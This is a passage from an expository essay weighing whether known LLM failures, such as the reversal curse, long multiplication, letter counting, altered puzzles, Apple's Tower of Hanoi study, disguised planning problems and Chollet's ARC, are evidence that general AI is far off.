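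This is the kind of theory that premise 4 requires, because it explains why a bigger network doesn't help. More data helps only if it includes the fact in the other order, and for most facts it may not. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that a few things appear in text constantly and most appear rarely, so the problem would remain even after training on the entire internet.

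The same models succeed when the statement is in their prompt. LLMs are transformers, a type of network that uses a mechanism called attention to let the computation at each token draw on all the tokens before it. If the prompt states that Daphne Barrington directed the film and then asks who directed it, attention can match the title in the question to the title in the statement and retrieve the name next to it. Both halves of the fact are in the prompt, so their order hardly matters. The parameters only need to supply a general procedure for finding an answer in a text, which models practice a great deal during training.

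### What the curse implies about logic

LLMs can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is in the prompt, even for invented people, so the curse shows only that they don't learn "B is A" when next-token training teaches them "A is B". Berglund and colleagues add that a good predictor of text should have done better even without logic, because people often state the same fact in both orders, so seeing it in one order makes the reverse more likely to appear.

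*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, "a dog is an animal" does not imply that an animal is a dog, and a model that reversed everything it read would make many mistakes. The failures in the main experiment were still errors, though, because each description there belonged to exactly one person.

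People also find it harder to recall things backward, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no effect in people as stark as the models' score of zero.

Marcus praised the experiment in 2023 and called the result unsurprising. In 1998 he had found that neural networks had great trouble generalizing identity, the rule that the output should equal the input. Few colleagues believed him, and one reviewer accused him of a "terrorist attack on connectionism", the study of neural networks. He also saw a precedent in a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that anyone able to understand *a* in relation to *b* must also be able to understand *b* in relation to *a*. Marcus blamed the networks' lack of explicit variables, which he thought they needed to extrapolate beyond their training examples. He asked how AGI could be close if a system trained on billions of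 symmetrical relationships still had trouble with this one, and concluded that the field needed "genuinely new ideas".

The evidence only partly fits Marcus's diagnosis. A system that cannot handle variables should fail on unfamiliar names wherever they appear, yet GPT-4 could reverse a statement in its prompt. Marcus knew this, and replied that a model should transfer the rule between settings without special prompting. That is a reasonable demand, but failing to meet it is a narrower fault, in which the model has the ability but cannot apply it to stored knowledge.

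He also compared the result to a counterexample in mathematics, such as the number 9, which refutes the claim that all odd numbers are prime. The curse does the same to the claim that LLMs learn every simple pattern in their training data, but not to a forecast, which also depends on how soon someone will fix the fault.

### Remedies for the curse

Berglund and colleagues had already tried including many paraphrases, all in the original order, and examples of other facts in both orders, but neither helped. The remedies that do work train the model to produce A from B.

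Golovneva and colleagues at Meta trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

Another remedy is to train a model to fill in gaps instead of always predicting the next token. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained partly in this way, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. Modified fine-tuning then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

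*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared such methods on facts about invented celebrities. Gemma-3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, stayed near 0% on reversals after ordinary next-token training. It reached 45% when each training example began with a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out. BERT, an older and much smaller model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, reached 86.4%. When the researchers never blanked out the name, so that neither model had to predict it, both scored 0%.

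The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart. The models seem to have stored two separate facts rather than one they could use in either direction. A skeptic could fairly say that the remedy improves the models' answers without correcting how they store facts.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, another Google model, on the dataset of invented people. Gemini got almost no reversals right after fine-tuning on the dataset, but nearly all of them right when the whole dataset was in the prompt. The researchers then prompted a model to write out what followed from the training sentences, including their reversals, and added this text to the training data. This method took extra computation but no new architecture, and after fine-tuning on the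 enlarged data, Gemini did about as well as it had with the whole dataset in the prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception to the curse. Ordinary fine-tuning on a larger set of connected facts about invented categories was enough to produce better-than-chance results on reversals. They suggest that related facts can help. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" might infer that "eagles are a type of bird" partly because it also learned that eagles have wings. Much real knowledge is connected in this way, which may make the curse less noticeable in ordinary use.

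It is unclear whether the leading models still have this weakness. No one appears to have published a rerun of the celebrity test on the frontier models of 2025 or 2026, and the most recent direct test is the Gemma-3 experiment, which used a small model. The mechanism suggests that any model trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text will have the weakness for facts that the text states in only one order. But companies rarely disclose whether they add reversed or rewritten text to the training data. Asking about Tom Cruise's mother again would prove little, because the example is now famous. A good test would use obscure facts and turn off web search.

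### Multiplying long numbers

Multiplication is a different case because the training text explains its rules many times. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time.

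The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems to test whether a lack of training was the cause. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples showed every intermediate step. Training for much longer, at a cost of about $50,000, didn't help either.

The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen before instead of following a general procedure. The models were more likely to be right when parts of the calculation had appeared in training. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training examples, 82.3% of their right answers had at least one error in the working. The researchers also argued that small errors accumulate over many steps, and that telling a model to write out its steps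 could not solve this fundamental problem.

That last claim was too strong. Reasoning models soon handled bigger numbers by writing out their steps. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while the reasoning model o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025), o1 multiplied five-digit numbers correctly in all 30 attempts.

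The improvement was uneven. On the same five-digit products, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 4 of 30 right, while the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 got 28. Unfamiliar arithmetic also remained hard for small models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes multiplication in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters failed all 32 attempts on 6% of the three-digit problems and 74% of the four-digit ones.

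Even large models remained poor at multiplication when they did not write out their working. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models that used little or no reasoning were excellent at addition, but none scored above 60% on multiplication, measured by how many leading digits were right. Reasoning models did much better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the commercial ones had used them.

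Small models do worse still. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several of them multiplication problems to solve without tools or written working. Google's Gemma-4-E2B got 40% of two-digit products right but only 2.6% of three-digit ones. The wrong answers were often close, and those from a small Qwen model made by Alibaba were off by only 1.1% on average.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) investigated why training fails. The last digit of a product depends on only one pair of digits, but a middle digit depends on several pairs and on everything carried over from the right. A two-layer network trained directly on four-digit multiplication never learned the middle digits and got less than 1% of the answers right. A 12-layer network did no better. The researchers cite another group's model with 2 billion parameters, which stalled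 at 95%.

The researchers then trained the two-layer network differently. At first the examples included all the working, which they removed bit by bit until only the question and answer were left. The network reached 100%, so it had been able to represent the procedure, but ordinary training had not found it. In this case, making the network six times as deep did not supply the ability, as premise 4 would predict, but a modest change in training did, which counts against premise 5. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the problem as a line of text. A model with 321 parameters was enough when the digits were laid out in a grid.

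A calculator avoids the whole difficulty. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial chatbots often use such tools for larger sums.

### Counting letters

In 2024, the best-known example of a silly AI mistake was miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry". According to the magazine The Argument, most models then counted letters wrong about half the time. The usual explanation is that a model receives text as tokens, such as "st", "raw" and "berry", rather than as letters, and each token reaches the network as a single unit. English text in the test data of *SyntaxBench* (2026) averaged about 3.2 characters per token.

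Tokens make counting letters harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. For "strawberry" that is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, so a model that had learned the spelling of each token could add up the counts. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues found in *The Strawberry Problem* that models do learn letter-level skills, but suddenly and only late in training. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models contained more information about letter counts than shortcuts such as word length could explain. But small models often fail to use this information. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and some nearly always gave the same number, usually 1.

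A reasoning model can avoid the problem by spelling the word out, which puts each letter in its own token. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) shows one such model's reasoning about "strawberrry", spelled with an extra *r*. The model listed the letters one by one and correctly counted four *r*s, although it also miscounted the *r*s in the ordinary spelling as two.

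Companies may have fixed the failure more directly, by training models on the famous question itself. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents evidence that developers did this with recent models. It also reports that leading chatbots answered the question correctly in November 2025 but could still fail on slight variations, such as misspellings and made-up words. The Argument found that ChatGPT still failed at this kind of task, such as counting how many times *n* occurs in the days of the week, even though models could by then solve historic mathematical problems.

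### Removing a flaw and bypassing it

Removing a flaw means changing a model so that the method that used to fail now works. A flaw is bypassed if the model gets the right answer another way but still has the weakness, as when someone who cannot multiply four-digit numbers in their head uses pen and paper.

Researchers have removed the multiplication flaw from tiny networks built for that purpose. They have also partly removed the reversal curse from small models, although those models seem to store each fact twice. There is little public evidence that anyone has removed either flaw from a leading model. Leading models mostly get around their weakness at multiplication by writing out the steps or using tools, and they can count letters by first spelling out the word.

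The reversal curse is harder to bypass. A model can reverse a fact in its prompt, but it first has to get the fact there. If it cannot recall Tom Cruise from his mother's name, it cannot write down the sentence that connects them. It could search the web, or it could go through a list of actors and recall each one's mother, but the list has to include the right actor.

A flaw that is easy to work around is weak evidence about timelines. The forecast is about what whole systems will be able to do, and a system that multiplies correctly with a calculator can do work that needs multiplication. Scaling alone may never teach the network to multiply long numbers in one step, which would make premise 4 true of the network. Premise 5 would still be false of the system, because adding a calculator takes far less time than inventing a new architecture.

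Skeptics can reply that workarounds have drawbacks. Kreitner and colleagues call tools and long reasoning "merely crutches", which use up time and tokens and keep the network from calculating internally. A workaround also helps only when the model uses it, so a chatbot that doesn't stop to spell a word may still miscount its letters. Marcus's more basic objection is that if all these failures come from one general fault, fixing or avoiding them individually leaves that fault in place, and it will cause trouble on tasks without a known workaround.

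The experiments only weakly support the idea of a single fault, because they point to three different causes. Next-token training stores facts in one direction, ordinary training doesn't teach models how distant digits in a long multiplication depend on each other, and splitting text into tokens hides individual letters. A flaw would be stronger evidence for long timelines if it had no easy workaround and kept whole systems from doing important work.

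## Altered and enlarged puzzles as tests of reasoning against memory

Gary Marcus explains most of the failures he collects by arguing that neural networks handle examples like the ones they trained on and tend to break down on others. If he is right, an LLM that solves a puzzle may have recalled the solution or assembled it from similar ones, and it should fail when someone changes the puzzle in a way that wouldn't trouble a person who understood it. From 2022 on, several research groups tested this idea by altering the rules, numbers, names or size of familiar problems.

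### What counts as outside the training distribution

Marcus's standard example comes from his 1998 work on the identity rule. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. It learned to copy new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Given 1111, it would output 1110. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so training had only pushed the last digit of the output toward 0. A person who saw the same examples would probably guess that the rule was "copy" and answer 1111.

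In a 2025 blog post, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus traces his current criticism of LLMs to this work. He also cites his 1999 experiment in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that standard neural networks of the time could not.

In the copying experiment, an example is outside the training distribution if its probability under that distribution is exactly zero, as it was for every number ending in 1. There is no such clear line for a model trained on most public text. The sum 48,173 + 29,664 may never have appeared on the web, but millions of other sums have, so whether it counts as new depends on whether one considers the exact characters or the type of problem. Researchers usually call a problem out-of-distribution when they think it is much rarer in the training data than the ordinary version.

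This looseness can make the argument circular. If a critic decides that a problem was outside the distribution because the model failed it, no result could count against the claim that models fail outside the distribution. A fair test has to specify the alteration in advance, and the altered problem should be no harder than the original for someone who understands it.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

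In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took 11 tasks and changed one rule in each, keeping the general procedure the same. For addition, they changed the number base. In base 9, for example, you carry at nine rather than ten, so 35 + 26 is 62 instead of 61.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4 on a thousand two-digit sums in each of five bases, with instructions to think step by step. GPT-4 got 98.2% right in base 10, 74.0% in base 16, 60.2% in base 8, 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. It had mostly understood the instructions, because it was right at least 90% of the time when asked which number comes next in a given base.

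Other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when lists started at position 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at judging whether chess openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops had traded places, on a test where guessing would have scored 50%.

Wu and colleagues attributed part of the pattern to memory, since the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. But scores on the altered tasks were usually above chance, and models that did well on the ordinary version of a task tended to do better on the altered version too. They therefore described reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum.

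Part of the drop also came from how GPT-4 was prompted. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and in base 8 it reached 99.9%. GPT-4 could carry out most of the altered procedure once it had seen examples, so premise 2 is weaker here than it appeared from the first scores. A gap of more than 10 points remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

People might also do worse in base 9, at least at first. Wu and colleagues guessed that people would do worse under time pressure but not with ample time to reason and revise, though they didn't test this. Some of the altered tasks may also be harder. The study tested models from 2023, before reasoning models existed, so its results are weak evidence about current systems. But at least some small reasoning models still had trouble with unfamiliar bases in 2026, as the results on base-7 multiplication showed.

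### The same question with different numbers

Changing the number base changes the rules of a problem. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) instead changed only the numbers in a short question, so each version is a new instance of the same problem. Given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too.

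The researchers used four pairs of numbers and three kinds of instructions, with at least 30 attempts at each combination. Most models were right less than 20% of the time. GPT-4o did best with about 65%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 43%. The usual mistake was to leave Alice out.

Scores on individual versions of the problem often differed widely from the averages. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Yet most models, including some that never solved the original question, could answer how many siblings Alice had or how many girls there were in total, so they could read the problem, do the addition and treat Alice as a girl. Adding the redundant statement that Alice is female raised the average scores.

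These swings are good evidence for premise 2 as it applied to the LLMs of early 2024. If a model had worked out that Alice counts as a sister, it should still have counted her when the numbers changed. A hurried person might also overlook Alice, but it is hard to see why they would do so with four sisters and not with one. The models did not reason reliably, but Nezhurina and colleagues did not conclude that they could not reason at all, because the better models usually gave correct reasoning with their correct answers.

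The researchers then wrote a harder question about cousins. GPT-4o answered it correctly less than 20% of the time, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, the strongest model tested, was almost perfect with all six sets of numbers. The smaller o1-mini nearly always failed, so training a model to reason was not enough by itself. Changing the numbers still affected o1-preview on a question more complicated than the family ones. Its success rate on this question, about overlapping circles of colleagues, ranged from below 60% to above 80%.

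Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the same idea to school mathematics. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also wrote harder versions with additional conditions, and others with an irrelevant detail. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

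| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that LLMs cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The first two columns are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o did equally well with new numbers, and o1-mini did slightly better. A model whose true accuracy is 92.7% would score 96 or more on 100 questions about one time in seven, so o1-preview's drop could be due to chance. Other researchers raised a similar objection, and Mirzadeh and colleagues agreed that the drops are not significant under those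 critics' assumptions. They still thought contamination was a likely cause, because 21 of 25 models scored unusually well on the original questions.

Irrelevant details lowered GPT-4o's score by more than 30 points and o1-preview's by about 15, and these drops are much harder to explain away. Two small models did no better when the researchers gave them worked examples in which the right answer ignored such a detail. This counts against the explanation that a model might reasonably assume every number matters because textbook problems rarely include useless information. Mirzadeh and colleagues expected that the results of a student who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much when only the names changed, but they didn't measure this. For the strongest of the models tested, the effect of new numbers had almost disappeared, while the effect of irrelevant details had shrunk but was still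 large.

### Apple's enlarged puzzles

In June 2025, several of the same researchers, most of them at Apple, published a study that increased the size of puzzles instead of changing their content. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with the help of a third peg and without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
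- Checker Jumping: make red and blue checkers trade places along a row that has one empty space, by sliding and jumping forward.
- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A program checked every move. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

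The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles in length with each added disk. To move *n* disks, a solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If M(*n*) is the smallest number of moves, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take more than a million.

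On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model solved almost none of the large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower but almost never solved the eight-disk one. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web and so rarely appeared in the training data. That explanation fits Marcus's argument, but they inferred the scarcity from the failures and did not measure it.

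Two other findings seemed worse for the models than the collapse itself. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it began to write less reasoning, although it usually had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, it still failed at about the same size.

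A small, steady error rate could make accuracy appear to collapse suddenly, even if there is no puzzle size at which reasoning stops. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk tower 18.2% of the time. A solver that gets each move right 99.3% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would do about as well over 255 moves. It would succeed 43% of the time with seven disks and 3% of the time with nine. A steady error rate would not explain why the models wrote less, however. Shojaee and colleagues later reran R1 at temperature 0, and it still collapsed. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not a tendency to make occasional mistakes.

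### The dispute over the Apple study

Marcus called the study "pretty devastating" to LLMs. He pointed out that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, had solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957, and that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn it. If billion-dollar systems could not solve the puzzle, he argued, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". He left open the possibility that other forms of deep learning might succeed.

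Within days, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The most damaging objection concerned River Crossing. The researchers had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and had counted the models as failing them.

Lawsen's second objection was that the required answers were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, and a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550. Lawsen acknowledged that most models had collapsed well before the limit, and suggested that they had stopped early to avoid a tedious answer. In someone else's replication, one model's output included this reason for stopping.

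Third, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely.

Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised paper that dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They argued that their main findings stood. Models had mostly failed River Crossing starting at three pairs, which is solvable. On the eight-disk tower, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before any limit on length could matter. They also noted that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing a program that solves one does not show that a model can carry out the steps.

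The reply is convincing about eight disks and about what a program shows. But a system that writes and runs a correct program has still solved the puzzle by getting around the weakness, as with long multiplication. Marcus had already objected in his post that the code LLMs write is unreliable too.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position already reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits were not the whole explanation. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often moving back and forth without progress.

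The results for River Crossing were different. In tests limited to solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It also had little trouble with the two-person boat, where the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The early collapse on this puzzle was a weakness of particular models, and a different model avoided it within months.

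Marcus admitted that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which weakens the Apple paper's argument. He answered that people invented computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of machines. This is a sensible goal, but it sets a higher standard than matching people, and it makes premise 3 depend on his definition of AGI. Failing to meet that standard at eight disks does not show that LLMs reason less well than humans.

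Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple researchers, gave Marcus a better defense of their work. He said that their case rested on what the models did during the process, including their failure to benefit from the algorithm, and that the researchers were not holding models to a standard people could not meet. A person with the algorithm on paper might be slow but could check each move against it. But following an algorithm requires choosing the right move and keeping track of where the disks are, and a model could be failing at either. *LEAD* (2026) separates the two by giving models the best strategy and having them write the move and the resulting position at each step.

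### Planning problems with disguised names

The longest-running of these tests, *PlanBench* (2022), is a benchmark from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University that uses another version of Blocks World. Models must produce a sequence of actions that turns one arrangement of blocks into another. GPT-4 failed most of the benchmark's task types. The group also made a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the structure of each problem but changes the names of the actions and relations. In a similar test in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), "stack" becomes "act3" and "on" becomes "pred7". Renaming doesn't affect conventional planning software, which ignores the names.

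LLMs scored much lower when the names in the problems were disguised. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports results on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary LLM, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, solved 62.6% of the plain problems and 0.8% of the disguised ones. No ordinary LLM reached 5% on the disguised version. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) argues that if the models could combine steps of reasoning, most of this gap should close once the prompt explains how to translate the names back.

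o1-preview, the first reasoning model, did far better, solving 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In case the disguised problems had leaked into its training data, the researchers made a new version with random strings as names, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of those. Its success rate also fell on longer problems, to 23.6% on plain problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. It correctly identified 27% of the problems with impossible goals, and for most of the others it produced a full plan that could not work.

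People also make mistakes in Blocks World. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a preliminary human score of 70% for finding the shortest plan. But that was on the plain version, and a human score with random names would be the more useful comparison. Most people would probably find names like "pred7" confusing, at least until they wrote down a translation.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave newer models a much harder test. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds taken from an international planning competition. The largest Blocks World problem had 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names.

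| Solver | Plain problems solved, out of 360 | Disguised problems solved, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 solved none of the problems once they were disguised, while GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer than before and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, solved 6% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote far more reasoning on the disguised problems, and all the LLMs used vastly more computing power than the conventional planner.

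These results also weaken the general conclusion many readers drew from Apple's study. The new models produced several correct plans of more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729, more than a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi requires. This shows that an LLM can carry out a very long sequence of steps without a mistake, though it does not prove that GPT-5 could solve that tower. LLM plans can also be efficient. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that Gemini 3 Pro's plans were close to the shortest possible, even for disguised Blocks World problems.

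Marcus could reply that these problems were still inside the training distribution. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized disguised problems of four of the eight kinds by their structure, including Blocks World and the box-pushing game Sokoban, even though every name was random. On the four kinds it never identified, it still solved 134 disguised problems, compared with 141 plain ones. These models therefore don't depend on familiar words or on recognizing the puzzle by name.

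However, all eight kinds of problem come from a public competition, and the model may have trained on many like them. The results refute the claim that LLMs fail whenever someone disguises a known kind of problem, but they cannot show how well a model handles a kind it wasn't trained on. Testing that requires new kinds of puzzles, such as the ones François Chollet designed.

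## Chollet's claim that language models cannot adapt, and three ARC tests of it

François Chollet thinks a model can learn any number of familiar tasks without becoming more intelligent. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test for the ability to adapt that such a model lacks, using tasks meant to be new to every solver. ARC is a good test of the argument from failure because Chollet published his theory before most people had heard of LLMs, kept some of the problems private, and later co-founded an organization that scores the models itself.

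### Skill and intelligence

Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. A chess program may play very well because its programmers wrote the strategy into it or because it practiced on millions of games. Either way, its play doesn't show how quickly it would learn a different game.

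He also gave a formula. If one leaves out the weights for different tasks and courses of training, and compares systems that reach the same level of skill, it comes to:

intelligence = average over tasks of G / (P + E)

G is the generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples don't provide. P is the priors, the share of the solution that the system had before it started learning. E is experience, the relevant information the system received while learning. If the system failed to absorb some information and had to receive it again, that information counts each time, so E can be greater than 1.

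Suppose two programs learn a new card game and both end up winning 60% of their matches. Both start with the same knowledge, P = 0.1, and G is 0.5. The first program needs a few dozen practice games, so its E is 0.4. The second needs many thousands, so its E is 3.9. The first scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the second 0.5/(0.1 + 3.9) = 0.125. They are equally skilled, but on this task the first is eight times as intelligent. The gap may be larger, because after thousands of games few situations in a match are new. If that lowers the second program's G to 0.1, its score falls to 0.025.

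Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a solution, and no general procedure can find that length. ARC is a practical substitute. Each task comes with only a few examples, which keeps E small. The tasks require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which keeps P about the same for everyone.

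Chollet's definition is open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. This matters for premise 3, that general intelligence needs the missing ability, because a model with enormous experience could match people on most intellectual tasks and still do poorly by Chollet's formula. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of this to him in June 2024, in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet agreed that memorization could automate almost anything that never changes. But he said the world changes every day, so no developer can train a model in advance on everything it will meet.

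### Stored programs and new ones

By 2024 Chollet had applied this theory to LLMs in detail. He described an LLM as a store of millions of small programs, each a reusable way of turning an input into an output. In his account, the model responds to a prompt by retrieving the program that fits best and running it. It can also blend similar programs to handle slight variations, but he argued that it cannot build a program for a task unlike any it has trained on.

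*Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* quotes Chollet's example of an equation of the form ax + b = c. Most people solve it with a procedure they learned at school, which he counts as retrieval even when the numbers are new. Someone who knew only basic arithmetic and worked out how to find x would be doing what he calls synthesizing a program. He said LLMs could retrieve procedures but could not synthesize programs, "at least not on their own".

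He gave Patel another example, the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. According to Chollet, LLMs could encode a message with a shift of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed with a shift of nine. A general procedure would work equally well for any shift. When Wu and colleagues changed number bases, GPT-4 had similarly done worse in unusual bases, but usually still better than chance.

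Chollet said that LLMs can be tremendously useful for automating known tasks (quoted in Willison, 2024). He also thought that machines could eventually adapt to new ones, and he wanted to combine two existing methods. Discrete program search tries combinations of basic operations until one reproduces all the examples. It can learn a rule from one or two examples, but the number of combinations grows rapidly as programs get longer. Deep learning needs far more data but is good at guessing. Chollet proposed that a neural network suggest which programs to try, so that the search could skip the rest. In October 2024, he and ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop still maintained in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was not enough to beat ARC (Knoop and Chollet, 2024).

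The early ARC results fit this account. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force program search, while GPT-3 solved none. Jack Cole's team reached 35% with a small language model, but only by training it further on each test puzzle as it came up. Chollet told Patel that such models got 1% or 2% without that step.

Patel replied that many people who expected AGI soon already agreed that LLMs needed some way to think before answering, but thought it would be fairly easy to add. Chollet called it "the very hard and unobvious part". The two were disagreeing about premise 5, that whatever supplies the missing ability is many years away, and both treated it as a question that evidence would settle.

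Chollet had compared program synthesis to a smart pupil who improvises and retrieval to a studious pupil who memorizes. A commenter replying to the post about ax + b = c questioned whether there are two kinds of reasoning, and asked why the studious pupil couldn't be GPT-4 and the smart one GPT-6.

### One task from each version

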